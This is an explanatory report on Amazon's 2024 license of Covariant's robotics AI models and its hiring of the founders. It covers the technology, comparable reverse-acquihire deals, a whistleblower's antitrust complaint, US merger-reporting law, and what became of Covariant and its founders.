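# Amazon's 2024 Deal to License Covariant's Robotics AI and Hire Its Founders

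## What did Amazon and Covariant agree to in August 2024?

On August 30, 2024, Amazon announced that it had licensed the AI models of Covariant, a California startup that made software for warehouse robots. Amazon was also hiring three of Covariant's four founders and about a quarter of its staff. It did not buy the company, which continued to serve its existing customers under new leaders. Neither company published the price. Several large technology companies made similar deals in 2024, which critics regard as disguised takeovers.

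### Covariant and its model

Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, founded Covariant in 2017 as Embodied Intelligence with three of his former students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. According to the encyclopedia entry *Covariant (company)*, Abbeel, Chen and Duan had worked together at OpenAI, while Zhang came from Microsoft. They set out to write software for robot arms that other companies already sold. Their product, the Covariant Brain, let these arms pick goods out of bins, sort orders and unload pallets. GeekWire reported that the company had more than 160 employees on LinkedIn by August 2024. Its customers included the medical supplier McKesson, the German retailer Otto Group and Radial, which packs and ships online orders for retailers.

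Investors had put $222 million into Covariant, including $75 million in an April 2023 round that reportedly valued the company at $625 million. Bloomberg Law's *Robot Software Maker Covariant Gets Takeover Inquiry From Amazon* (2024) gives a higher total of $245 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. The lower figure seems more reliable because the funding rounds in the encyclopedia entry add up to $222 million.

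In March 2024 Covariant released RFM-1, short for Robotics Foundation Model 1. A robotic foundation model is a large AI model trained on data from many robots and tasks, meant to control robots in many situations. Older warehouse robots needed custom code for each new job or a narrow model for one kind of task, and they handled objects nobody had planned for poorly.

RFM-1 learns the way a chatbot's language model does, by predicting the next token. In a language model, a token is a small fragment of text. Covariant also converted images, video, robot movements and physical measurements into tokens, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to predict the next token of any kind. Because all the data is in one format, the model can take in one kind and produce another. For example, given a view of a bin and a proposed movement, it can generate a short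 video of what the objects will probably do. A robot can compare several such predictions before it moves and choose the action with the best predicted result.

The same design lets a worker instruct the robot in plain English and lets the robot ask for help. *Conversational Robots* describes a demonstration in which a robot reported that it could not get a good grasp on an item. The operator told it to move two centimetres from the top and gently knock the item over. The robot did so, then found a new way to pick it up. Covariant also said that a robot could learn from its failed attempts within minutes, while earlier systems took weeks or months.

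Nearly all of this is the company's own account of a new product. SiliconANGLE's *Covariant develops video-generating AI model for powering warehouse robots* (2024) reported in March that customers' robots would start to receive RFM-1 "in the coming months", so they could have used the model only briefly before Amazon signed. The data behind it was better established. As Chen pointed out, there is no equivalent of the internet to copy robot movements from, and Covariant had recorded tens of millions of movements by robots in its customers' warehouses. Covariant said most public datasets came from laboratories.

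### Why Amazon wanted it

Amazon's robots mostly carry things. The company bought Kiva Systems in 2012, whose robots lift whole shelves and bring them to human pickers. WIRED's *This Could Be the Start of Amazon's Next Robot Revolution* puts the fleet at around 10,000 mobile robots in 2013 and 750,000 by 2023. Amazon had also built systems that grab and sort packed boxes. But people still had to pick up individual products, which may be slippery, floppy or a shape the robot has not handled before. Covariant had spent seven years trying to automate that step.

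*Amazon Boosted by Covariant*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared Covariant's hundreds of robots with Amazon's 750,000 and concluded that the deal would multiply the installed base by several orders of magnitude. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. The article's estimate is too high, because robots that carry shelves have no use for a model of grasping, and Amazon spokesperson Alexandra Miller told WIRED only that the models would power "some of the robotic manipulation systems" in its warehouses. Access to Amazon's data is a more convincing attraction. Chen had said in March that the main obstacle to better models was getting enough data, and few companies handle as many different objects as Amazon does.

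Covariant had its own reasons to want a large partner. Yaro Tenzer, who runs the competing firm RightHand Robotics, told WIRED that startups in this field have to pay for AI development, customize every installation and wait through long sales cycles, all at once. Tenzer thought a new picking team at Amazon would most likely need several years to produce results. As a competitor, Tenzer is not a neutral source, but RightHand presumably faced the same problems as Covariant.

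### The announced terms

The first term was a non-exclusive license to Covariant's robotic foundation models, according to Amazon's announcement. On its face, this left Covariant free to keep using the models and to license them to others, including Amazon's competitors. A whistleblower later alleged that the price was $380 million and that the deal heavily restricted Covariant's freedom to do so. WIRED wrote that the license also covered Covariant's data, while Amazon mentioned only the models. The difference matters if the data was the scarcer asset.

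Amazon also hired Abbeel, Covariant's chief scientist, Chen, its chief executive, and Duan, its chief technology officer, along with a group of research scientists and engineers. They joined Amazon's Fulfillment Technologies & Robotics team to build Covariant's technology into Amazon's operations and continue research there. Amazon said the group was about a quarter of Covariant's employees, or roughly forty people based on the LinkedIn count.

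Covariant was to continue operating. Ted Stinson, the chief operating officer, became chief executive and ran the company with Zhang, the fourth co-founder. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon hires founders of AI robotics startup Covariant* (2024) referred to "the three founders", wrongly implying that there was no fourth. *Alternatives to Acquisitions*, a later roundup from DeepLearning.AI, incorrectly stated that the deal took place in October and that Amazon hired most of the staff.

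Amazon said the models would help its robots generalize from what they learn, making its warehouses safer and more efficient. Covariant gave a vaguer reason. According to *Amazon hires three of the founders of AI robotics company Covariant* (Michel, 2024), the company said the deal would "optimize" its business position so that it could keep inventing solutions for its customers. It promised to keep improving the Covariant Brain and supplying it to industries from groceries to pharmaceuticals. Neither company explained why Amazon was licensing the technology instead of buying Covariant.

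Amazon and Covariant seem to have discussed a purchase at some point. On July 31, a month before the announcement, Bloomberg reported that Covariant had received takeover interest from Amazon, citing people familiar with the matter. Both companies declined to comment. When the deal was announced, Bloomberg's *Amazon to hire Covariant founders to expand warehouse automation* (2024) added that people with knowledge of the matter had earlier said Amazon was purchasing the company. These sources are anonymous and may have used the word "purchase" loosely. If they were right, the two companies either changed the deal's structure late or had discussed several structures all along, and the reports do not show which.

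### What a reverse acquihire is

The deal was closer to a reverse acquihire than to an "acquihire", the term Bloomberg used. In a reverse acquihire, a large company hires a startup's leaders and key staff and pays to license its technology. The startup stays legally independent, and no shares need to change hands. An acquihire is the purchase of a whole company mainly to obtain its employees. The buyer pays the shareholders, takes over everything the company owns and often shuts the product down.

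Some writers use "reverse acquihire" as an accusation. Alex Heath of The Verge, in an article republished by TechYes, described reverse acquihires as deals in which the hiring and the license are "designed to disguise what is actually an acquisition". Ha (2025), in *Amazon AGI Labs chief defends his reverse acquihire*, uses the term neutrally, for hiring key people and licensing technology instead of buying the company outright. The neutral sense is more useful because whether a given deal disguises an acquisition should be decided on evidence rather than by the name.

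Such a deal is awkward for the startup's investors, because the buyer hires the people who made their shares valuable without buying the shares. Three deals earlier in 2024 handled this problem in different ways.

In March, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two co-founders of the chatbot maker Inflection AI, along with most of its 70 employees. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* broke the payment down into $620 million for the license and about $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, confirms that both Inflection and its shareholders signed the waiver, and that Microsoft also enlarged a line of credit to the startup and lent it engineers for a transition period.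 Raines's *Amazon acquires AI startup one employee at a time* reports that most of the money went to investors, who got back one and a half times what they had put in.

Amazon made a similar deal in June with Adept, a startup that built AI agents for office software. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* that Adept would receive around $25 million and that its investors would recover roughly the $414 million they had invested. The founders, who did not want their investors to lose money, arranged for them to be repaid indirectly, out of funds that Amazon had paid.

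Google paid far more, $2.7 billion, in its August deal with the chatbot company Character.AI (Çelebi, 2024). Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

| Deal | Reported payment | Share of staff hired | License | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Most of 70 employees; "almost all" of the team, per the CMA | Non-exclusive | A small firm customizing AI models for business clients |
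| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | About $25 million to Adept; investors roughly recovered $414 million | About two thirds | Non-exclusive | About a third of the staff, selling AI agents to businesses |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and 30 of about 130 employees | Non-exclusive | Most of the staff; chatbots built on other developers' open models |
| Amazon–Covariant, August 2024 | Not disclosed | Three founders and others, about a quarter in all | Non-exclusive | About three quarters of the staff, a co-founder, the customers and the Covariant Brain |

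The best estimate is that Amazon hired about two thirds of Adept's employees, but the sources disagree. GeekWire, writing about Covariant, said that about a third had joined Amazon, while Albergotti wrote that about a third had stayed at Adept. The Verge first reported that Amazon had hired 80 percent, then corrected this to "close to" 66 percent, which fits Albergotti's account, so GeekWire probably reversed the fraction. In GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*, Amazon said that around 20 people would remain. Adept had about 100 employees on LinkedIn, which would suggest that 80 percent left, but LinkedIn counts are rough, and 20 people would be a third of a workforce of 60.

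Covariant kept roughly three quarters of its staff, as Character.AI did, whereas Microsoft took most of Inflection's workforce and Amazon took most of Adept's. Character.AI stopped developing its own models, but Covariant said it would keep improving the Covariant Brain. Headcount can understate what a company loses in such a deal. The quarter who left Covariant included the chief executive, the chief scientist and the chief technology officer, along with the kind of researchers and engineers who had built its models.

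### The iRobot precedent

Amazon had recently tried to buy another robotics company outright. In August 2022 it agreed to acquire iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but the two companies called off the deal on January 29, 2024. They said in a joint statement that it had "no path to regulatory approval in the European Union". They withdrew before the European Commission had ruled, so the EU did not formally block the deal. Amazon paid iRobot a termination fee of $94 million, according to Digital Commerce 360's *Amazon drops iRobot acquisition after regulatory roadblocks* (2024). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that review mergers, said that its own investigation of the $1.4 billion deal had found significant concerns. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, complained of "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles".

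Five months later Amazon made the Adept deal, and two months after that the Covariant one. The iRobot episode gave Amazon a reason to prefer deals that regulators were less likely to hold up, but it does not show that Amazon acted on that reason. The worry about iRobot was specific to a product that competes for shoppers on Amazon's own store, where the FTC had looked at whether Amazon would favor its own goods over those of rivals. Covariant sold software to warehouses, so a regulator reviewing an acquisition would have had to look for some other harm, perhaps to retailers like Otto Group that would have depended on a supplier owned by Amazon.

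There are also commercial reasons to leave a company behind. Albergotti argued that Amazon wanted Adept's people but not its models or sales business. Microsoft told the CMA much the same about Inflection, saying it did not need the company's chatbot because it already had one. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the CMA redacted from its published decision. It is plausible that Amazon likewise had little interest in running Covariant's business of installing robots for other retailers, but Amazon has not said so.

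## Did the deal have to be reported to the government?

Amazon and Covariant probably did not have to report the deal under the rules as the FTC's staff applied them in 2024. The answer depends on contract terms the companies have not published, and certain restrictions on Covariant would have made the deal reportable. In January 2025, the Washington Post reported that a whistleblower had complained to federal regulators that Amazon had in effect bought Covariant. The whistleblower alleged that Amazon had arranged the purchase as a license and a round of hiring to avoid merger review, in which a competition authority examines whether a deal would harm competition.

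### The complaint and the replies

The Post obtained the filing, according to Newsmax's *Whistleblower* (2025). The details below are allegations drawn from other outlets' summaries of the Post's article, not from the complaint itself.

The fullest summary is in *Inside AI #4*, a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. It gives the price as $380 million and reports that deal documents restricted Covariant's ability to sell licenses to others, allegedly turning it into a "zombie", a company that still exists but has little future. None of the summaries specifies whether the contract banned such sales, capped them or attached a cost to them, though the difference is important.

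In a recording, "the company's CEO" allegedly said that Amazon chose this structure because a direct acquisition "would have had a transaction blocked". The newsletter does not name the speaker, but the context points to Covariant's chief executive, not Amazon's. Stinson, who took over that job after the deal, seems a more likely speaker than Chen because the remark refers to a structure already chosen. Either man could have known what Amazon's negotiators had told Covariant, but his remark would still be weaker evidence of Amazon's motives than Amazon's own documents.

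The newsletter refers only to "federal regulators". One of them was the FTC, which confirmed that it was reviewing the complaint but declined to comment further, according to Fabbri in *Whistleblower Alleges Amazon's AI Licensing Deal Violated Antitrust Laws*. It is unclear whether the whistleblower also wrote to the Department of Justice (DOJ), the other US agency that reviews mergers.

Amazon defended the deal's structure as legal. It said that its license was non-exclusive, that Covariant remained free to pursue other deals, and that the arrangement did not limit Covariant's ability to compete. The summaries do not include a response from Amazon to the recorded remark.

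### The reporting test

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, or HSR Act, requires companies to report large acquisitions to the FTC and the DOJ and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. Fridman writes in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (2026) that Congress passed the act because the agencies could already sue over harmful mergers but struggled to stop them in time, and merged companies are hard to separate.

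The Act covers acquisitions of voting shares, assets, and controlling stakes in unincorporated businesses. If a buyer acquires none of these, the parties do not have to file, whatever the price. Otherwise, they must file if the deal meets the FTC's three tests and no exemption applies.

The commerce test is easy to meet, since only one party's business has to affect commerce. The size-of-transaction test depends on thresholds that the FTC adjusts every year. According to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2024), a deal worth $119.5 million or less needed no filing in 2024, while one worth more than $478 million needed a filing regardless of the parties' size. Between those figures, the parties had to file only if they also met the size-of-person test, which is based on the size of the companies.

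According to Fabbri, the complaint said that $380 million exceeded the $119.5 million threshold. That is correct, but a deal of $380 million falls in the middle band, so whether it had to be reported would also have depended on Covariant's size. The comparison is relevant only if the $380 million bought something the Act covers.

### Why the reportable value could be zero

The FTC's Premerger Notification Office, which runs the reporting system, has long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset for HSR purposes. It reasons that the owner can still use the technology, so nothing has really been transferred. An exclusive license does count as an asset, even if it lasts only a few years or covers only one use of the technology.

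"Exclusive" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In 2005 a lawyer asked the FTC staff about a license that barred the technology's owner from licensing it to anyone else. The owner could still make the products itself, though it had no plans to. The staff replied that the license was non-exclusive, and gave the same answer when told that the owner would have to pay the licensee a fee for making the products. According to a 2009 letter, a license must be exclusive "even against the grantor" to count. In that case the FTC staff agreed that a drug company could leave the value of its license out of the calculation, even though the contract called the license exclusive.

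Hiring staff is not reportable either, according to a May 2026 analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. If Amazon received only a non-exclusive license and a group of new employees, the reportable value of the deal was zero, regardless of how much Amazon paid.

*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, makes the same argument and adds that two things that are not reportable separately do not become reportable together. But the staff letters it cites for this point concern combinations of licenses, not a license that comes with a team. In another exchange, about aircraft parts, the company seeking advice told the FTC staff that it would not hire any of the licensor's employees. The staff agreed that its licenses were not assets, but they did not have to consider what happens when the people who built the technology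 move with it.

These letters are also informal advice that may not reflect the views of the FTC's commissioners, and the FTC warns companies not to rely on them in place of the law. Still, a company that followed a position the staff had held for decades would have a good defense if accused of breaking the law.

### If the $380 million bought assets

If the whole $380 million instead paid for assets, the deal would have had to be reported only if Amazon and Covariant met the size-of-person test. In 2024, this test generally required one party to have at least $239 million in annual sales or total assets and the other to have at least $23.9 million. Amazon exceeded the higher threshold many times over.

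For a target that is not a manufacturer, the lower figure of $23.9 million applies only to total assets. Sales count only if they reach the higher figure of $239 million, as both Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Annual Jurisdictional Thresholds Revisions Effective Late February 2024* (2024) and the legal handbook *Mergers and Acquisitions* explain. Covariant mainly made software, so it was probably not a manufacturer, and nothing suggests its sales were near the higher figure. The question is therefore whether it had $23.9 million in assets on its books.

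Covariant most likely met the test, but not by enough to be certain. The relevant figure comes from the company's latest regular financial statements, which must be no more than 15 months old, according to *Size of Person Threshold Test*, a chapter on the HSR rules. Covariant has not published its accounts, but it had raised $75 million in April 2023. If its roughly 160 employees cost $250,000 each a year, or $40 million in total, and it had no revenue or other savings, it would have had about $48 million left from that round at the end of 2023 and $28 million at the end of June 2024. The $250,000 is a guess, and a company that installs robots has other costs. But Covariant also had paying customers, and probably some money from earlier rounds.

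In that case the parties should have filed and waited. The maximum penalty for failing to do so was $51,744 a day in 2024, or about $18.9 million for a full year.

### Rule 801.90 and the Canon–Toshiba case

Under Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" their obligations under the HSR Act, and must apply the Act to the substance of the transaction. If the whistleblower's account is true, the agencies could apply this rule to Amazon's deal.

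The best-known precedent involves two Japanese companies. In March 2016 Toshiba was in financial trouble and agreed to sell its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon. It needed to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for merger review. HSF Kramer describes what the companies did instead:

1. Toshiba set up a special-purpose company, a shell with no business of its own.
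2. It divided the ownership of the medical subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one nonvoting share and options to obtain about 135 million ordinary voting shares.
3. Canon paid $6.1 billion for the nonvoting share and the options.
4. The shell took the 20 voting shares for a nominal payment, so on paper it controlled the subsidiary and Canon did not.
5. Canon then reported the deal, received clearance and exercised its options in December 2016. The subsidiary bought out the shell's shares at a price fixed in advance.

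The agencies concluded that Canon had really acquired the subsidiary in March, because it had paid in full and carried all the risk, while the shell had no stake in whether the business gained or lost value. Without the shell, the deal was an ordinary acquisition that closed nine months too early. The agencies sued in June 2019, and Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each.

Afterwards the FTC's staff explained that they identify an avoidance device by asking whether the benefit that motivated the deal's structure came from avoiding or delaying a filing. In 2020 they described this as a "but for" test, which asks whether the parties would have chosen the same structure if they had not had to file and wait. A legitimate business reason for the deal is no defense. Toshiba had a legitimate need for money, but it got the money in time only because it delayed the filing.

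On this test the recorded remark would be damaging to Amazon. If Amazon would have bought Covariant but for the fear that regulators would block the purchase, then avoiding review was the point of the structure. (Amazon could answer that it would have preferred a license anyway, for commercial reasons.)

But the rule requires more than a bad motive. After the agencies disregard the device, they must still find a reportable acquisition in the substance of the deal. That was simple in Canon–Toshiba because Canon ended up owning the company. Amazon does not own Covariant, and nothing in the announced terms would later give it ownership. If the agencies look past the form of the Covariant deal, they may find the same license and new employees.

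### Is know-how an asset?

Fridman, a law student at the University of Chicago, argues that an AI startup's most valuable assets are its know-how and business information, and that a reverse acquihire transfers them to the buyer along with the people. The agencies could therefore treat such a deal as an acquisition of assets under the existing Act. Fridman cites the FTC's treatment of intellectual property licenses, guidance from foreign authorities, and divestiture orders, in which the government makes a merging company sell part of its business and may count intangible assets as part of that business.

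HSF Kramer disagrees, at least about Rule 801.90. In an analysis of Nvidia's later deal with the chip company Groq, the firm argues that a deal with real economic substance does not break the rule unless it also involves subterfuge. It finds the same features in the earlier cases: someone holding shares on the buyer's behalf, payment before clearance, or ownership that shifts once clearance arrives. A typical reverse acquihire has none of these. In one of the cases, the construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in its target Koppers, just under the reporting threshold at the time, while a partnership it had formed with two financial institutions bought more. Beazer later took over the partners' shares under options agreed in advance, and paid a $760,000 penalty.

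The word "subterfuge" does not appear in Rule 801.90, and the FTC staff's test is broader than HSF Kramer's. But a good example supports the firm's reading. Companies may price a deal just below the threshold specifically to avoid filing, and they break no rule because the substance of the deal is below the threshold. So purpose alone cannot be enough. HSF Kramer advises companies on mergers and has an interest in a narrow reading, but its logic seems right on this point.

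The remaining dispute is over assets. Fridman's argument is harder to apply to the Covariant deal than to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the article's main example. Fridman proposes that regulators consider how much the buyer paid, how many people moved, and whether the buyer took over what the startup had been doing. The alleged $380 million is large, at about 60 percent of Covariant's reported 2023 valuation. But a much smaller share of the staff moved than at Inflection, and Covariant did not announce a change of business.

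A deeper problem for Fridman's case is that two companies can have the same know-how at once, whereas a machine can be in only one factory. If Covariant's remaining engineers could still build and improve its models, Amazon's gain did not deprive Covariant of the knowledge, and the transfer looks much like a non-exclusive license. Fridman's case is stronger if only the people who left understood the models well enough to develop them.

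CCIA objects that labor is not an asset, citing an antitrust provision under which labor is not "a commodity or article of commerce". This does not quite answer Fridman's argument, which is about what the employees know, not their labor. CCIA's practical objection is better. Companies must decide whether to file before the deal closes, when nobody can know whether the startup will later change direction, so they need tests they can apply in advance.

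The history of the law also offers evidence both for and against Fridman's reading. Fridman shows that Congress repeatedly closed loopholes. For example, the Clayton Act of 1914 covered only purchases of shares, so in 1950 Congress extended it to assets. But it did so by passing a new law. The FTC (2013) likewise adopted a formal rule when it wanted more drug licenses reported. The rule covers only pharmaceutical licenses that transfer "all commercially significant rights" to a patent, even if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on covering reverse acquihires and non-exclusive licenses, which Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment new changes HSR form and reporting* (2026) describes as "non-notifiable" today. This suggests that Fridman's reading is a plausible basis for a future rule but a weak basis for penalizing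 a deal from 2024.

### Which facts would matter most

The restrictions on Covariant are the most important part of the complaint, and their exact wording could decide the case. A ban on licensing the models to other companies would probably not be enough to make the license exclusive. The FTC's staff considered almost the same restriction in 2005 and called the license non-exclusive because the owner could still use the technology itself. Covariant could apparently do so too, since it was to go on supplying the Covariant Brain.

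The analysis would be different if the contract limited Covariant's own use of its models, for example by barring it from putting them into online retailers' warehouses and reserving that market for Amazon. Amazon would then hold an exclusive license for one use of the technology, and the staff do treat such a license as an asset. The parties would have had to value that part of the license, and the size-of-person test would apply if it was worth between $119.5 million and $478 million. No published summary of the complaint alleges such a term, but "restrictions" is vague enough to include it.

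The "zombie" allegation could also support treating the license as exclusive. HSF Kramer accepts that a license can be non-exclusive in name but exclusive in fact, and gives the example of an owner that keeps its legal existence but dissolves after granting the license. If Amazon and Covariant both expected Covariant to wind down, its right to use the models would have been worth little, and Rule 801.90 would allow the agencies to look past the license's wording. Internal forecasts from the summer of 2024 would be better evidence of what the companies expected that August than Covariant's later fate, because a startup can also fail for ordinary reasons.

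The recorded remark would make it much easier to show that the parties wanted to avoid review, but it could not make a non-exclusive license count as an asset.

### Reportable and illegal are different questions

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, whether or not the parties had to report them. The agencies often challenge deals below the HSR thresholds, according to HSF Kramer, and they can do so after closing.

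Whether a deal had to be reported is a separate question from whether it harmed competition. In Canon–Toshiba, Canon received clearance for its purchase but still paid a penalty for closing too early. Conversely, Amazon's deal could have harmed competition even if Amazon had no duty to report it. To prove harm, the government would need evidence about the market, for example that competing retailers had lost an important supplier of picking software and had no good substitute. One executive's prediction that regulators would have blocked a purchase does not show that a purchase would have been illegal.

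Section 7 also requires an acquisition, so Amazon could argue again that it acquired nothing. That argument would be weaker here because the staff's letters interpret "asset" under the HSR Act, and a court deciding a section 7 case would not have to follow them.

The government could avoid having to prove that the deal was an acquisition by using the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A contract that stopped Covariant from licensing its models to Amazon's competitors would count as an agreement even if it wasn't an acquisition. Those restrictions might also be easier to remedy than the hiring, because a court could order Amazon to give them up but could hardly order Abbeel, Chen and Duan to go back to work at Covariant.

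## What happened to Covariant and to the people who left?

Since August 2024, Covariant founders Abbeel and Duan have published robotics research at Amazon, and in December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of the team that builds its most advanced AI models. Little is publicly known about how Covariant has done since the founders left. Claims about who profited from the deal come mainly from accounts of the whistleblower's complaint.

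### Covariant after September 2024

Ted Stinson and Tianhao Zhang took over a business with around 120 employees, if the LinkedIn count was right, and customers whose robots still needed support.

It is unclear how many people Covariant has employed since its deal with Amazon, whether it has won customers, raised money or laid off staff, and whether it has licensed its models to anyone else. The newest item listed in Robotics 24/7's *Covariant Profile* is the magazine's own report on the deal, dated September 3, 2024. This is weak evidence about Covariant's later activity, since the magazine may have stopped updating the page, and a supplier can maintain robots for years without making news.

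### Who received the money?

The alleged price of $380 million is more than the $222 million that investors had put into Covariant, but less than the company's reported 2023 valuation of $625 million. These figures don't show anyone's actual return, because the alleged payment was for a license. A license fee normally goes to the company that owns the technology, which can keep the money, pay its debts or pass some of it on to shareholders.

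If Covariant had paid all $380 million to its shareholders, with the same amount for every share, the investors who put in $75 million in April 2023 would have received about $46 million, a loss of nearly 40 percent. This assumes that the $625 million valuation included their money, which would have given them 12 percent of the company. Those who invested in 2017, when Covariant raised $7 million, could have made many times their money from the same payout.

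Venture investors usually protect themselves against such losses by holding preferred shares. If the company is sold, these shares let investors recover their investment before the founders and employees receive anything. With this protection, the 2023 investors would have got their $75 million back. If all the investors had taken back only what they put in, $158 million would have remained for everyone else.

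Covariant's investors could have had weaker protection than in an ordinary takeover, because Amazon took a non-exclusive license instead of buying the company. Startups' charters often treat an exclusive license of nearly everything the company owns as a sale, which triggers the investors' right to be repaid first. A non-exclusive license may fall outside that wording, though the investors could have negotiated better terms before they agreed to the deal.

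According to accounts of the complaint, the founders allegedly received large payouts, while the deal heavily diluted the stakes of investors and ordinary employees and left them with very little. (A company dilutes its shareholders by issuing new shares to others, so each old share represents a smaller part of the business.) If this is true, most of the $380 million did not go to the investors, even though repaying them in full would have taken only $222 million.

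The allegation also leaves unclear what the founders were paid for. Money for their Covariant shares would have come from the same funds as payments to other shareholders. Salaries and stock from Amazon would normally be separate from the license fee and paid in addition to it, as compensation for future work. Employees who stayed at Covariant kept any shares they had in the remaining company, whose value is unknown.

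The price of a license is not a reliable guide to investors' returns. In Amazon's deal with Adept, the founders had arranged to repay their investors out of other money from Amazon. Covariant's investors may or may not have had a side arrangement.

### Abbeel's move to frontier models

Abbeel kept his professorship when he joined Amazon. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a paper about robots that learn by imitating people, lists him in its acknowledgments as a Berkeley professor and Amazon Scholar in March 2025. It also states that the research took place at Berkeley and had no connection with Amazon. By December, Abbeel was an Amazon Distinguished Scientist in robotics, according to Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025).

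That month Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reorganized the company's AI work. In a memo to employees that Amazon published, Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of the largest AI models, chip design and quantum computing. Rohit Prasad, who had led the work on Amazon's Nova models, was leaving. Abbeel took over the frontier model research team, which builds the base model, and was also to continue his work with the robotics team. Jassy cited Abbeel's knowledge of generative AI and of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

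Abbeel's group, by then called Frontier Model Research, became more important in 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon had stopped actively developing most of the Nova models and was moving resources to the group. A new model was due that fall at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* described the change as one big bet in place of many. Both outlets wrote that Abbeel had joined Amazon through its "acquisition" of Covariant, though Amazon never bought the company.

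DeSantis presented a new model called Ergo at re:Invent in early December 2026. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Moore (2026), in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*, reported the launch as the next step in Amazon's AI plans. The Chinese technology writer 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, says it has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. In Amazon's results, it ranked first among American open-weight models on seven coding tests.

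Ergo is probably the model that Abbeel's group was preparing, since it appeared at the conference where Amazon was expected to show one, but DeSantis's other teams may have built part of it. Abbeel's most prominent job at Amazon is now not closely related to warehouse robots. That job is poor evidence of what Amazon wanted in August 2024, because Jassy gave it to him more than 15 months later.

### Robotics research at Amazon

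Abbeel and Duan publish their robotics work with an Amazon team, Frontier AI & Robotics (FAR). In a job advertisement, *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)*, Amazon describes the team's task as developing foundation models that let robots perceive and interact with the world. Covariant had a similar aim for RFM-1, but FAR's best-known result concerns humanoid robots, which Covariant did not sell.

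The project, OmniRetarget, addresses a problem in teaching humanoids from recordings of people. A robot's limbs have different proportions from a person's, so a program that copies every pose exactly can leave the robot's hands short of a box or its foot above a step. OmniRetarget instead preserves the relationships between the body, the objects and the ground, according to IEEE RAS's *Lujie Yang on Teaching Humanoid Robots by Preserving Interactions*, an interview with the lead author. If the person in the recording grips a box, the robot should grip it too in the converted movement. The researchers then use the converted movements to train a controller by reinforcement learning.

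A video on the *OmniRetarget* project page shows a humanoid carrying a chair to a platform, using it as a step to climb up, then jumping off and rolling to absorb the landing. Its control software uses only the robot's sense of its own body, with no visual input, so it would not see if someone had moved the platform. A warehouse robot faces a different problem because it has to find one product in a crowded bin.

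The work won two best-paper awards at ICRA 2026, a major robotics conference. Wu, one of its three first authors, lists Abbeel and Duan among the nine authors. Both appear to co-lead the FAR team.

Another ICRA 2026 paper is closer to Covariant's old interest in robots that improve from their own attempts. Jiang, a scientist at FAR, wrote it with Duan, Abbeel and others. The method starts with a controller trained to copy demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to add corrections to its movements. Copying gives the robot a reasonable starting point, so it does not have to discover the whole task by trial and error.

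Chen is not an author of either paper, and his later role at Amazon is unclear. As a former chief executive, he may well have moved into management, where people publish less.

### Are Covariant's models running in Amazon's warehouses?

Amazon planned in 2024 to use the models in some of its robots, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

The models would be useful mainly on robot arms, which make up a small part of Amazon's fleet. According to 具身志's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026 but only several thousand arms that handle products or packages directly. The figures come from an Ars Technica interview with Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics business. Even if Amazon had put Covariant's software on every arm, the software would control less than 1 percent of the fleet, though that would still be perhaps ten times as many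 robots as Covariant's customers had in 2024.

One of these arms, Sparrow, uses a foundation model to gather leftover stock into fewer containers, so engineers don't have to write separate rules for every product. Covariant offered much the same advantage. But when Amazon announced the deal, it said it was already doing its own research on AI models for its robots. Sparrow's model could therefore come from Amazon, Covariant or both.

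Results from Vulcan, an arm that reaches into crowded storage compartments, show how difficult picking remained. Between January and March 2025, it removed the item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. Its software failed to plan a movement for about 19.4 percent of requests, which Vulcan passed to a person. If there were no other losses, it completed roughly 73 percent of all requests.

Those figures date from about half a year after the Covariant deal, which is too early to judge what the new team contributed. Amazon expected to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027. Yaro Tenzer's prediction that the team would need several years to produce results still looks reasonable.

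### Did Covariant become a "zombie"?

According to accounts of the complaint, the whistleblower alleged that Amazon owed Covariant a final licensing payment of $20 million, on top of the $380 million, one year after the deal closed. Covariant was supposedly a "zombie" that existed only on paper, to collect that money.

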